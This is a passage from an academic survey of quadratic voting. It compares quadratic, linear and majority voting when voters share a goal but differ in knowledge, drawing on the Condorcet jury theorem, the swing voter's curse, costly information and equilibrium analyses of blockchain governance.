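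At s ≈ 0.76, QV would lose about 10%, the same as majority rule loses when values follow a bell curve. (Weyl gives 57%, but that is the variance, s².) QV could do much worse if most people bought almost no votes and a few bought enormous numbers for no good reason. The loss disappears if people enjoy raising their side's share of the published total. That motive weakens as the electorate grows, and with s = 1 the loss in a town of 10,000 would be at most a quarter of a percent.

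Weyl disagrees with Kaplow and Kominers mainly about whether the votes people buy for pleasure or out of duty would still be proportional to how much they value the outcome. If everyone buys one vote regardless of how much they care, the total doesn't reflect the strength of their preferences, which QV is meant to measure, and adding voters doesn't fix this.

Weyl also assumes that errors and enthusiasm are equally common on both sides. If one side's members bought 50% more votes per dollar of value, they would win with just over two thirds of the other side's total value, however large the electorate. Weyl says that such a bias could do more harm than the underdog effect, because rational updating wouldn't limit it, but he considers it unrealistic. His view is hard to accept when a church or a union encourages its members to buy more votes on an issue.

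## Pooling knowledge when all voters want the same outcome

So far, voters have known what each option was worth to them. The five households choosing a contractor for their shared drain instead have a common value, meaning that they all want the better contractor, but they are unsure which one that is. A voter's *precision* is the probability that they correctly judge which option is better. A household with a precision of 0.5 does no better than a coin toss. The best voting rule is the one most likely to choose the better contractor.

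### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose all voters have the same precision, above one half, and err independently. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. If each of the five households has a precision of 0.6, the majority picks the better contractor 68% of the time. With 101 households, it does so about 98% of the time. If precision is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. With a precision of 0.4, the majority of 101 households would be right only about 2% of the time.

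Independence matters because if all 101 households relied on the same online review, they would all be right or wrong together, and the majority would be no more reliable than one household. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, points out two other assumptions, that everybody votes and that all opinions are equally reliable. In practice, a few people usually know a lot about an issue and many know little.

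### How much each opinion should count

Suppose the two contractors are equally likely to be the better one before anyone gives an opinion. A household with precision p that recommends the first contractor multiplies the odds in that contractor's favour by p/(1−p). A household that recommends the second divides the odds by the same amount. If mistakes are independent, the group should multiply all these factors together and choose the first contractor if the result is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each voter's weight is

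w = ln(p/(1−p)).

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies this problem for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as three department heads who manage a firm. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (Shapley and Grofman) derives the same weights and states both conditions, independence and even odds beforehand.

If three people have precisions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the group should follow the expert, whose precision is 0.9. The expert's weight is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, while the other two have about 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, too little to outweigh the expert. Following the expert gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote. If the best-informed person's precision is only 0.65, their weight falls to 0.62, so the other two should win when they agree. A majority vote is then right 67.2% of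 the time, compared with 65% for following the best-informed person. Majority voting becomes the better rule when that person's precision falls below about 0.69.

These weights are hard to use because someone has to know how good each voter's judgement is. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) note in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that the best rule is not anonymous, since it depends on who cast each vote. If a committee asked its members to rate their own judgement, they could exaggerate without penalty, just as people can when a group asks them how much they care.

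### Letting voters choose their own weight

QV might solve this problem by letting voters choose how many votes to buy. Those who are sure can buy many, while those who are unsure can buy few and in effect defer to the others.

A voter's *stake* is what they gain if the group picks the right option. A vote that decides the outcome gains the voter this stake with probability p and loses it with probability 1−p, so on average it is worth the stake times 2p−1. If all voters have the same stake and pivotality, they therefore buy votes in proportion to 2p−1 under the quadratic price. The table compares these purchases with the ideal weights, counting a voter with precision 0.6 as 1.

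| Precision | Ideal weight | Votes bought under QV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 11.3 | 4.9 |

The two columns nearly match for voters with modest knowledge, but QV gives too little weight to people who are almost certain. If five neighbours with a precision of 0.6 all disagreed with one expert at 0.9, they would outvote the expert 5 to 4, although the group should follow the expert. The group would lose little in that case, because the expert would be right only 54% of the time when all five disagreed.

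Suppose the household on the street that inspected the first contractor's earlier work has a precision of 0.75 and the other four have 0.6. The best rule is to follow the inspector unless all four others disagree. This is right 76.3% of the time, compared with 75% for always following the inspector and 73.4% for majority rule. If the households voted in the proportions in the table, the result would always match the best rule, and nobody would need to know who the inspector was.

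However, the five households would not be equally likely to change the outcome, and the inspector has to pay for votes that benefit all five. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* proves that QV can do worse than linear voting under these conditions.

### The argument from the best equilibrium

Weyl gives a more general argument for QV, based on McLennan's 1998 result about games in which all players have the same goal. The plan that gives the group its best chance of choosing correctly is an equilibrium. If one voter could do better by departing from it, everyone else would do better too, so it wouldn't have been the best plan.

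Under QV, voters can copy anything they could do under majority rule by all buying the same number of votes, and they can also show how sure they are. The best plan under QV should therefore be at least as good as the best plan under majority rule, and Weyl expects it to be strictly better for almost any pattern of information. People who care equally can still differ in what they know, so Posner and Weyl make the same case against critics who say that QV has nothing to measure when everyone has the same interest.

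McLennan's result implies that QV has at least one equilibrium as good as any under majority rule. It doesn't imply that voters will find that equilibrium, or rule out others that are much worse. Bad equilibria certainly exist under majority rule. If all five households plan to vote for the first contractor whatever they have learned, no household can change the result alone, so none gains by deviating. To show that QV is better in practice, one would need to go beyond McLennan's result and establish either which equilibrium people reach under each rule or that even QV's worst equilibrium is good.

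Applying it to QV also leaves a gap, because each voter would rather let the others pay. If everyone following the best plan bought a thousandth as many votes, the decision would be the same and each would pay a millionth as much. They could then cut back again in the same way, so voters always have a reason to buy fewer votes, and an equilibrium may not exist. Weyl proposes smoothing the outcome when the vote total is near zero, as in the private-values model, so that cutting back has a downside. This should restore an equilibrium, but perhaps not a perfectly efficient one in a small group. He believes that QV would still do much better than majority rule in almost any large group whose members know more than a plain yes or no, but he hasn't proved it.

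### When people differ in both wants and knowledge

Weyl's most specific evidence is an example in which voters disagree about what they want and are also unsure of the facts. Suppose a town votes on a bypass. Its value to each resident has a common part, such as its effect on flooding, which nobody knows for certain, and a personal part of either +1 or −1. Each resident has a rough indication of the common part. (Weyl first describes the common part as either +1 or −1, but his calculations let it take any value around zero, as this account does.) In a large town, the personal parts nearly cancel out, so the efficient decision depends on whether the common part is positive.

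If majority rule did pool what residents know about flooding, the result would be close only if the common part was near zero. A resident whose vote mattered could then infer that flooding was a minor issue and would do best to vote on personal preference alone. Since everyone would reason this way, the votes would contain no information about flooding, which contradicts the assumption. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1997 that majority rule can pool knowledge in elections like this if some well-informed voters are almost indifferent, because they vote on the facts, but in Weyl's example everyone has a definite preference.

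Under QV, a supporter who hears that the bypass would cause flooding buys slightly fewer votes, so residents can convey what they know without changing sides. The adjustments are small because a resident whose votes matter can still infer that the common part is near zero. Each adjustment shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/3) as the town grows, but there are N of them, so their total grows as N^(2/3), faster than the random imbalance in personal preferences, which grows as √N.

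If the indications have a typical error of 1, each resident in a town of 1,000 adjusts by about a tenth. When the common part is 1, the adjustments add up to the purchases of 100 ordinary supporters, against a typical random imbalance of about 32. With a million residents, each adjusts by only a hundredth, but the total equals the purchases of 10,000 supporters, against an imbalance of about 1,000. The information eventually outweighs the random imbalance as the population grows, but its advantage grows slowly. Weyl conjectures this equilibrium from approximations. He has no general result for mixed cases, which he says have been challenging to analyse.

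### Deferring by staying at home

Majority rule also lets people who know little defer to others by abstaining. In 1996 Feddersen and Pesendorfer explained why such people might want to abstain even if voting costs nothing, and called the reason the "swing voter's curse".

If the other voters are right more often than not, the better option is more likely to lead by one vote than to trail by one. A mistaken vote does harm when the better option leads by one, because it turns a win into a tie, while a correct vote helps when the better option trails by one. A mistaken vote is therefore more likely to matter than a correct one, so someone whose judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss does better to abstain.

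In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model without committed partisans, people know either everything or nothing, and the ignorant abstain. McMurray lets precision vary continuously and finds that many people with quite modest knowledge still vote. In a large electorate, the cutoff is the precision T that satisfies

T/(1−T) = √(q/(1−q)),

where q is the average precision of those who vote. If precision is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the cutoff is about 0.71, slightly below the average precision of 0.75 in the whole electorate. About 59% of people vote, and the better option gets about 85% of their votes. Even if a fifth of the electorate were infallible and the rest were spread evenly as before, half of the fallible people would still vote.

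McMurray also proves that the strategy most likely to produce the right decision is an equilibrium and involves some abstention. Forcing everyone to vote, or discouraging people just above the cutoff from voting, would therefore make mistakes more likely. Several laboratory studies that McMurray cites found that people vote strategically, although in one very simple experiment they didn't.

Abstention is a cruder way to defer than buying fewer votes. A voter with a precision of 0.71 counts as much as one with a precision of 0.99, even though the second voter's ideal weight is about five times as large. McMurray suggests that allowing several votes per person would let people defer partially, and notes that investors can do something similar by trading any quantity of an asset.

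How much this finer control helps depends on the size of the group. With precisions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, abstention is enough, because the two less informed voters can leave the decision to the expert. On the street with the inspector at 0.75, if households can only vote on their own judgement or abstain, their best option is to leave the decision to the inspector, which is 1.3 percentage points worse than the ideal rule. In a large electorate with independent judgements, majority rule is nearly always right, so QV has little room to improve on it. Small groups have more to gain from better weights, but the assumption of equal pivotality is least reliable for them.

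### Who takes the trouble to learn

All of this takes voters' knowledge as given. But becoming informed takes effort, and in a common value setting the benefits go to everyone.

Suppose the better contractor is worth $40 more to each of the five households, all of which have a precision of 0.6. One household could spend a morning looking at the contractors' earlier jobs, which would cost it $10 in lost time and raise its precision to 0.9. If the others then followed its advice, the chance of a correct decision would rise from 68% to 90%. The improvement is worth about $8.70 to each household and $43 to all five together. No household would spend $10 to gain $8.70, so none of them looks at the earlier jobs.

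QV does nothing to fix this, since it charges for votes but doesn't pay anyone for knowing more. It also favors learning a lot over learning a little more than majority rule does. Under majority rule, the gain from casting an informed vote is proportional to 2p−1, where p is the voter's precision, so a voter with a precision of 0.9 gains four times as much as an equally pivotal voter with 0.6. Under QV, the better-informed voter also buys four times as many votes, and the gain after paying for them is 16 times as large.

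#### Influence follows effort

Unequal learning can shift power between voters even when everyone has one vote. Heese (2020), in *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics*, gives the example of a reform whose effects are uncertain. Whatever the facts are, a majority and a minority want opposite outcomes, but the majority has little to gain and the minority a great deal. If learning the facts takes no effort, everyone learns them and the majority wins. If it takes too much effort, nobody learns them and the result doesn't depend on the facts. In between, only the minority finds learning worthwhile. The uninformed majority splits its votes about evenly, so the informed minority wins.

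More generally, Heese (2022) finds in *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* that a voter's influence is proportional to how well informed they are, as long as learning isn't too expensive. In an example with 31 voters, a third of them in the minority, the cost of learning rises with the square of the precision gained. The majority's preferred outcome wins 65% of the time if both groups care equally, 50% if the minority cares twice as much, and 21% if it cares four times as much.

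The cost of learning thus works much like the price of votes under QV. If x extra points of precision cost x^d, a person who cares k times as much has about k^(2/(d−1)) times the influence in a large electorate. People who care more are more likely to acquire information, and they acquire more of it. Heese's main theorem requires d to be above 3. When d is just above 3, influence is nearly proportional to how much people care, as under QV. When d is very large, influence is nearly equal, as intended under majority rule. Majority rule may therefore already have some of QV's advantage in measuring intensity, if people who care more also learn more.

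These results describe only the most favourable of three equilibria, the one in which voters make the most effort. When some voters learn more, the election can become closer, which gives others more reason to learn. But if few people learn, the result may be certain in advance, so nobody has much reason to start. In the equilibrium with the least effort, the election follows voters' prior beliefs. Heese reports that an equilibrium with moderate effort also exists when everyone wants the same outcome, and that it leads even very large electorates to inefficient decisions.

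#### Paying people to be informed

Camara, Immorlica and Lucier argue in *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) that the standard methods for asking people what they want give them too little reason to find out. In their model, people don't initially know what an option is worth to them, but can learn with some effort. This problem affects QV as much as majority rule. It also affects Clarke's tax on voters who change the decision, because the tax encourages voters to report their opinions honestly but doesn't ensure that those opinions are informed.

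In the simplest version of their remedy, a committee decides by ordinary majority vote, but each member first predicts the margin and earns a generous payment for accuracy. To predict well, members have to learn what will influence their colleagues. Members who share a mistaken belief could predict better by discovering the mistake, so the payments encourage them to keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated, a condition Condorcet had to assume. In a large committee, these errors cancel out.

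Camara and colleagues prove that, as the committee grows, a mechanism of this kind makes the efficient choice in its favourable equilibria. In every equilibrium, it does at least as well as choosing the option that looked better before anyone learned anything. The best-equilibrium argument for QV lacks this second guarantee. But the organiser must be willing to spend unlimited amounts on each member, and the simple version with majority voting needs strong additional assumptions.

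*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* describes a mechanism that uses both quadratic votes and paid forecasts, which can come from either a prediction market or a series of bets. The votes and forecasts can interfere with each other. People might give false forecasts to get the project they want, or vote for a project because their forecast about it would earn them more.

Paying for knowledge is harder with a limited budget. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who vote on behalf of token holders on Cardano, a public blockchain. The delegates care only about their pay and the effort of evaluating proposals, and those who put in more effort attract more voting weight. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good or bad, and the budget could pay for enough effort to make two delegates infallible. If 101 delegates share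 the work equally, each one's chance of judging the proposal correctly rises from 50% to at most about 51%, and the committee is right at most about 58% of the time. Adding delegates lowers this limit. Condorcet's theorem fails here because each new member leaves less money to inform the others. The limit applies only when effort is equal, so the organiser could do better by concentrating the budget on a few people.

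Beccuti and Schneider also compare ways of dividing the money. If pay depends only on effort, delegates have no reason to vote either with or against their evidence. If the money goes only to the winning side, and only when that side includes a majority of delegates, honest voting becomes strictly better for delegates who have all put in the same effort. Under some conditions, this rule also leads to more effort. But it can have other equilibria in which delegates all vote the same way regardless of their evidence, because they get paid as long as they agree.

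## How the rising price of votes can let the less informed voter decide

Under QV, even already well-informed voters have to pay to use their knowledge, and each extra vote costs more than the last. In *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, Alon Benhaim, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas show that this rising price can leave a decision to a less informed voter where linear voting would let the expert decide.

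They had blockchain organisations in mind. The platform behind DAI, a digital currency meant to keep a stable value, lets its members vote on which assets can back the currency. The members all want the system to stay sound, but they don't all know how risky a new asset is.

### The model

A group chooses between two options, one of which is better for everyone. Voter i gains u_i, their stake, if the group picks the better option and nothing otherwise. Each voter correctly identifies the better option with probability p_i, their precision, which is at least one half. Voters' mistakes are independent, and everyone knows everyone else's stake and precision.

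Each voter buys a whole number of votes, possibly none, and casts them all for the option that looks better to them. Buying v votes costs v^m dollars, where m is 1 for linear voting and 2 for QV. The first vote costs $1 under both rules, but the second costs another $1 under linear voting and another $3 under QV. The organiser distributes each voter's payment among the other voters, so the group's total gain depends only on how likely it is to choose correctly.

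If the vote is tied, including when nobody buys any votes, the group gets the worse option. The researchers borrow this harsh assumption from cryptography, where designers often suppose that an attacker could tip a tied result at almost no cost.

### Two voters

Suppose two households share a drain and have to choose between two contractors. One household has inspected the contractors' earlier work and has a precision of 0.9. The other has a precision of 0.6. The right choice is worth $10 to each household.

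In equilibrium, the two households can't both hold votes. If one holds more than the other, the household with fewer votes never affects the result, so it could save money by buying fewer still. If they hold the same number, the group chooses correctly only when both are right, which happens 54% of the time. Either household would then do better to buy one vote fewer, because it would save money and leave the decision to the other, which is right more often (90% or 60% of the time, depending on the household).

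A household that is the only buyer needs just one vote. That leaves three possible equilibria, with the expert's votes listed first.

| Votes | Chance of a correct decision | When it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | u₁p₁ ≤ 1 and u₂p₂ ≤ 1 |
| (1,0) | p₁ | u₁p₁ ≥ 1 |
| (0,1) | p₂ | u₂p₂ ≥ 1 and u₁(p₁ − p₂) ≤ 2^m |

When nobody else has any votes, a first vote raises the chance of a correct decision from zero to the buyer's precision, so it is worth u_i·p_i. Once the expert holds a vote, the other household has no reason to buy any, because its votes would only make the decision worse. But if the less informed household holds the only vote, the expert might want to outvote it. That takes two votes, because one would only create a tie whenever the two disagreed.

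In the example, outvoting the neighbour raises the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 90%, which is worth $3 to the expert. The two votes needed cost $2 under linear voting and $4 under QV. The expert would therefore outvote the neighbour under linear voting, and (1,0) is the only equilibrium. Under QV, the expert would rather let the neighbour's decision stand, so (0,1) is also an equilibrium.

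QV still has the good equilibrium. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* counts one rule as worse than another if it has an equilibrium worse than all of the other's, or if the other has an equilibrium better than all of its own. With two voters, QV has every equilibrium that linear voting has, so it never counts as better. It counts as worse when taking over is worth between $2 and $4 to the expert and the less informed voter would pay for a first vote. With precisions of 0.9 and 0.6, that means the expert's stake is between about $6.67 and $13.33. An expert with less at stake wouldn't take over under either rule, and one with more would under both.

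An expert who accepts the neighbour's decision never gives up more than $4, the price of two votes, but other people may lose much more. If the less informed household had $1,000 at stake instead of $10, it would lose $300 on average by deciding for itself, and the expert would still have no reason to step in.

Both households would be better off in the good equilibrium, where, counting refunds, the expert expects $8 instead of $7 and the neighbour $10 instead of $5. If they could talk beforehand, the neighbour would surely agree to buy nothing. If the neighbour had to choose first, buying nothing would also be best, because the expert would then buy a vote. The bad outcome therefore requires people to choose at the same time, without talking, and to expect the less informed person to decide. That could happen among strangers online if, for instance, one of them had always decided such matters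 in the past. We can't infer from the model how often it would.

### When ties are not always harmful

The paper's appendices extend the result to other tie-breaking rules. In one, a tie preserves the status quo, which is equally likely to be the better or the worse option. In another, a tie produces the better option with a fixed probability, such as one half for a coin toss.

But this result fails when a fair coin toss breaks ties. If the neighbour holds one vote, the expert no longer needs two to affect the decision. Buying one creates a tie whenever they disagree, which raises the probability of a correct decision from 60% to 75%. That increase is worth $1.50 to the expert, and one vote costs $1 under both rules, so the expert buys it. The neighbour then does best to buy no votes, and (1,0) is the only equilibrium under QV as well.

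In general, the expert gains from matching the neighbour's single vote when u₁(p₁ − p₂) is greater than 2, which is exactly when the expert would take over under linear voting. This removes every case in which QV was worse. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* lists the relevant condition in one proof but does not account for it in the next.

The result still holds if ties usually produce the worse option. In the example, suppose a tie produces the better option 30% of the time. Matching the neighbour's vote would then raise the chance of a correct decision from 60% to only 66.6%, which isn't worth $1 to the expert. The bad equilibrium disappears once a tie produces the better option more than about 38% of the time. So the finding may apply to an online organisation that fears attackers, but not to two neighbours who would settle a tie by tossing a coin.

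#### If everyone has to buy a vote

*Study of Nash Equilibria in Blockchain Voting Systems* (Benhaim, 2022) analyses an earlier version of the model in which each voter must buy at least one vote. In that version, the high price of a second vote can do more harm, because the good equilibrium may no longer exist under QV.

Suppose the two households have $8 each at stake, and ties again produce the worse option. If each buys one vote, the decision is correct 54% of the time. If the expert bought a second vote, the expert alone would decide, and the decision would be correct 90% of the time. This improvement is worth $2.88 to the expert, and the second vote costs an extra $1 under linear voting or $3 under QV. The expert therefore decides under linear voting, while under QV both households stay at one vote. Neither rule has any other equilibrium.

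This example also works if a coin toss breaks ties. If each household casts one vote, the decision is correct 75% of the time, so the expert's second vote is worth $1.20, still between $1 and $3. The rising price therefore keeps the expert from buying a second vote, whatever the households expect of each other. But QV normally lets people buy no votes, and the less informed household would prefer to buy none.

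The higher price of a second vote can also stop the less informed voter from deciding the outcome. Suppose each household has $15 at stake, the precisions are 0.8 and 0.7, and ties go to the worse option. Under linear voting, there is an equilibrium in which the less informed household buys two votes and the expert buys one. The second vote is worth $2.10 to the less informed household and costs it $1 more. The expert would have to pay $2 for two more votes to outvote that household, but would gain only $1.50. Under QV, a second vote costs an extra $3, so only the expert, to whom it is worth $3.60, would buy one. Benhaim concludes that with two voters neither rule is always better.

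### Selling smaller fractions of a vote

In the original example, with $10 at stake for each household, QV made taking over expensive because the expert had to go straight from no votes to two. If the organiser sold tenths of a vote under the same price formulas, a household that decided alone would hold only a tenth of a vote. The expert could then take over with two tenths, which would cost 20 cents under linear voting but 4 cents under QV.

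When votes are sold in smaller units, linear voting, rather than QV, can leave the decision to the less informed voter. Suppose two people have 50 cents each at stake and precisions of 0.8 and 0.6. Taking over the decision is worth 10 cents to the better-informed voter, who would pay the 4 cents it costs under QV but not the 20 cents it costs under linear voting. The cost is the same under both rules if the smallest possible purchase is half a vote, and lower under QV if the smallest purchase is less than that.

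An organiser who wanted to keep selling only whole votes could lower the price instead. If the first vote cost 10 cents and the second another 30, the expert in the original example would pay 40 cents for both under QV to gain $3. Which of the two rules does better therefore depends on the smallest purchase the organiser allows and its price.

Selling only whole votes also removes an important feature of QV. In the large private-values elections that Lalley and Weyl studied, people buy small fractions of a vote for almost nothing. In this model, someone with a little knowledge has to pay $1 or stay out. But the restriction makes the model easier to solve, because voters can't keep cutting back to smaller fractions.

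### Three voters

With three voters, there are again equilibria in which nobody buys votes or only one person does, and buys a single vote. There are also equilibria in which all three hold votes and any two can outvote the third. The simplest is (1,1,1), where each holds one vote. In the others, one person holds one vote and the other two hold the same larger number, as in (1,3,3).

The probability that a majority of the three is right is

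P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Two conditions must hold for every voter i if (1,1,1) is to be an equilibrium. If j and k are the other two, then

u_i(P − p_j·p_k) ≥ 1, and

u_i(p_i − P) ≤ 3^m − 1.

The first condition means that nobody would rather abstain to save $1. If one person abstains, the other two must both be right, because they tie if they disagree. The second condition means that nobody wants to outvote the other two alone, which takes three votes against their two. The two extra votes cost $2 under linear voting and $8 under QV.

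Suppose an expert has a precision of 0.9 and a stake of $50, while two others have precisions of 0.6 and stakes of $10. With one vote each, they choose correctly 79.2% of the time. If the expert decided alone, this would rise to 90%, a gain worth $5.40 to the expert. Under linear voting, the expert would pay for the extra votes and the others would drop out, so the only equilibrium is for the expert to decide alone. Under QV, that is still an equilibrium, but so is each voter casting one vote.

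QV thus protects a majority from being overruled by one person. In the model, this protection never makes decisions more accurate, because a voter gains from taking over only if they are right more often than the majority. It could help if the group had overrated its expert. Suppose everyone believes the expert's precision is 0.9 when it is really 0.6. Under linear voting, the expert decides alone and is right 60% of the time, while a majority would be right 64.8% of the time.

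The group therefore gains 4.8 percentage points from the protection if the expert is a fraud and loses 10.8 points if the expertise is real. On these figures, the protection is worth having only if more than about 69% of such experts are frauds. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* doesn't consider fraud, because it assumes that everyone knows everyone's true precision.

The price makes less difference when all three have the same amount at stake. If each has $50 at stake, linear voting also has an equilibrium in which they share the decision, with the expert buying one vote and the others buying three each. To take over, the expert would have to spend $6 on six more votes and would gain only $5.40. Benhaim left out such equilibria when concluding that, with three voters, linear voting beats QV whenever the best-informed person is more reliable than the majority.

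The later paper includes them and proves that linear voting is never worse than QV for three voters with equal stakes. QV can be worse, as in the paper's example, where the voters' precisions are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.88 and each voter has $125 at stake.

| Who decides | Chance of a correct decision | Rules with such an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three | 98.9% | Both |
| Best-informed voter | 97% | Both |
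| Second-best-informed voter | 95% | QV only |

Taking over the decision from the second-best-informed voter is worth $2.50 to the best-informed voter, which is again between $2 and $4. But QV's extra equilibrium is only two percentage points less accurate than the worst equilibrium under linear voting, because these two voters are almost equally well informed. Letting the best-informed voter decide alone instead of the majority lowers accuracy by almost as much, about 1.9 points, and that can happen under both rules.

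#### When majority rule is at least as good

For groups like this one, a compulsory majority vote does at least as well as QV or linear voting. With three voters, QV and linear voting can produce only five levels of accuracy: zero, p₁, p₂, p₃ and P. The majority's accuracy, P, is always higher than that of the second- and third-best-informed voters. If it is also at least as high as the best-informed voter's, no equilibrium under the other rules can beat it. A compulsory majority vote guarantees that accuracy, whereas under QV or linear voting one person might end up deciding.

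This is the case whenever the best-informed person's log-odds weight is no greater than the sum of the other two weights, which is always true if all three are equally informed. If that weight is greater, letting the best-informed person decide is better than majority rule, and both QV and linear voting allow this. But QV may also have equilibria that do only as well as majority rule, or worse.

### Why most people in a large group buy nothing

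When people know their own values, QV can still work if free-riding shrinks everyone's purchases in the same proportion. But if they all want the same thing and have to buy whole votes, many buy none, and the result doesn't reflect what those people know.

Suppose every voter's precision is at least 1/2 + ε. Voter j's purchase can change the decision only if no more than half of the votes cast by everyone else are right. On average, at least a share of 1/2 + ε will be right. The more independent votes there are, the less likely it is that the share will fall as low as one half. A standard result in probability, called a Chernoff bound, puts a limit on the chance q_j that voter j's purchase matters:

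q_j ≤ 2 × e^(−2ε²(V/v_max − 2)).

V is the total number of votes that people have bought, and v_max is the largest number that any one person has bought. The expected gain from voter j's purchase is at most u_j·p_j·q_j, and buying anything costs at least $1. If the greatest possible gain is less than $1, the voter buys nothing. Taking logarithms shows that this happens when

V/v_max > ln(2·u_j·p_j)/(2ε²) + 2.

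The formula doesn't contain m, because the first vote costs $1 under both rules.

If every voter has $1,000 at stake and a precision of 0.6, then ε is 0.1. The logarithm of 1,200 is about 7.09. Dividing by 0.02 gives 354.5, and adding 2 gives about 356. So if nobody holds more than one vote, there can be at most 356 buyers, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. Increasing the stake to $1 million only raises the limit to about 702. The limit falls when people are better informed, to about 93 at a precision of 0.7 and a stake of $1,000, because people who can rely on the others' judgement have less reason to pay.

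The actual number of buyers can be well below this limit. When several people with a precision of 0.6 and $1,000 at stake buy one vote each, a buyer's vote matters only if that buyer is right and the others split evenly. Calculating this probability exactly shows that there can be at most 175 such buyers in equilibrium.

A majority of 175 people with a precision of 0.6 is right about 99.6% of the time, so free-riding does little harm to accuracy in this equilibrium. The remaining risk of error still costs each person almost $4 on average, or nearly $4 million in a group of a million. The members could remove most of that risk by buying a few hundred more votes between them, but nobody does because a buyer would pay $1 for a benefit that goes almost entirely to others.

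There is also a much worse equilibrium, in which one person buys a single vote and everyone else abstains. If all members have a precision of 0.6, the decision is then right only 60% of the time, even in a group of a million. Improving it would take several people starting to buy votes at once, because one more person buying a single vote would cause ties, and one buying two would only replace one 60% judgement with another.

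This can happen under both QV and linear voting. The two rules differ only when somebody else knows more than the person with the vote. The better-informed person must then pay $4 under QV or $2 under linear voting to outvote them. With $1,000 at stake, outvoting them is worth the price if it raises the chance of a correct decision by at least 0.4 percentage points under QV or 0.2 points under linear voting. So when the stakes are large relative to the price of a vote, the quadratic price hardly matters, but free-riding can still leave most of the group's knowledge unused.

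Compulsory majority voting avoids the problem. If everyone has to cast one vote and each person's chance of being right exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin, the chance of a correct decision approaches 1 as the group grows, as in Condorcet's theorem. *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* proves the same for vote buying at any price, including a quadratic one, provided everyone has to buy at least one vote and there is a ceiling on purchases. Without a ceiling, people could buy 1, 2, 4, 8 votes and so on, and the last buyer would hold more votes than everyone else together and decide alone.

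Real people may also free-ride less than the theory predicts. *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* tested a related problem, in which people with a common interest have to make an effort to become informed. Voters were less ignorant than standard theory predicts, so they made better decisions. But they still responded to the cost of information, so a price on votes would probably discourage some of them.

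### When evidence varies in strength

In the model, each voter receives evidence for one of the two options. The evidence is always equally reliable, and everyone knows how reliable it is, so the group learns nothing new from the number of votes a person buys. The researchers assume that each voter buys the same number whichever option the evidence favours. They prove that if everyone else does this, no voter can gain by doing otherwise or by voting against their own evidence. It makes no difference whether people buy their votes before or after they learn which option their evidence supports.

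In reality, the household that inspects the contractors' work might find a collapsed drain or only a suspicious crack, and nobody else would know how strong its evidence was. Weyl expects QV to pool knowledge well because voters can buy more votes when their evidence is stronger. The model leaves out this variation in the strength of evidence, so it doesn't refute Weyl's argument.

Letting people buy more votes when their evidence is stronger can improve a group's decisions. Suppose an inspector is certain half the time and no better than a coin toss the other half, for an average precision of 0.75. A neighbour has a precision of 0.6, each of them has $20 at stake, and ties go to the worse option. If the inspector always decides, the group is right 75% of the time. But there is also an equilibrium in which the neighbour always buys one vote and the inspector buys two when certain and none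 otherwise. The group is then right 80% of the time. Taking over when certain is worth $8 to the inspector, which is enough to pay for two votes under either a quadratic or a linear price. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer a quadratic price to a linear one.

*Ballot Richness and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2025) used experiments to compare majority voting with continuous voting, which lets people express themselves much more finely. In groups whose members had information of different quality, continuous voting did better on average, but by less than predicted. People with intermediate information overestimated how important their votes were under continuous voting. If they made the same mistake under QV, they might buy votes when they should leave the decision to someone who knew more. The experiments tested the effect of letting people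 vote more finely, so they can't show whether a quadratic price would discourage the experts.

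## When the voters who know more want the opposite outcome

The household that inspected the contractors' earlier work wanted the same thing as its neighbours. If it were secretly in business with the worse contractor, it would use its knowledge against its neighbours. *A Study of Quadratic Voting* (Liang, 2021), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, examines this kind of conflict between informed officials who may be able to steal public money and uninformed taxpayers who would lose it.

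In Weyl's bypass example, residents also differed in what they wanted and what they knew, but bad news about flooding made the bypass less valuable to everyone. In Liang's model, news that makes a proposal more valuable to taxpayers makes it more harmful to officials.

### A free safeguard against theft

A town votes on a safeguard that would prevent theft by officials and cost nothing. Officials have an opportunity to steal with probability p. They know whether they have one, but taxpayers know only p. If theft is possible and voters reject the safeguard, each of the N_g officials steals s dollars. Every dollar stolen costs the taxpayers θ dollars in total, which they share equally. θ is above 1 because theft also wastes money and damages public services. The safeguard is therefore efficient whenever theft is possible, and makes no difference otherwise.

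Liang uses the smoothed rule of Eguia and colleagues, under which the chance that the proposal passes rises gradually with its lead in votes. Write q for pivotality when theft is possible. An official who can steal would lose s if the safeguard passed, and so buys q·s/2 votes against it. The taxpayers would together save θ·s·N_g, but only if theft is possible, so they buy p·q·θ·s·N_g/2 votes for it. Subtracting the officials' votes from the taxpayers' gives a total of

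(pθ − 1) × N_g·s·q/2.

Everything after the bracket is positive, so the total has the same sign as pθ − 1. If p is below 1/θ, the safeguard will probably fail to pass when theft is possible. When theft is impossible, officials don't care about the result and buy no votes, so the taxpayers' votes will probably pass an unnecessary safeguard.

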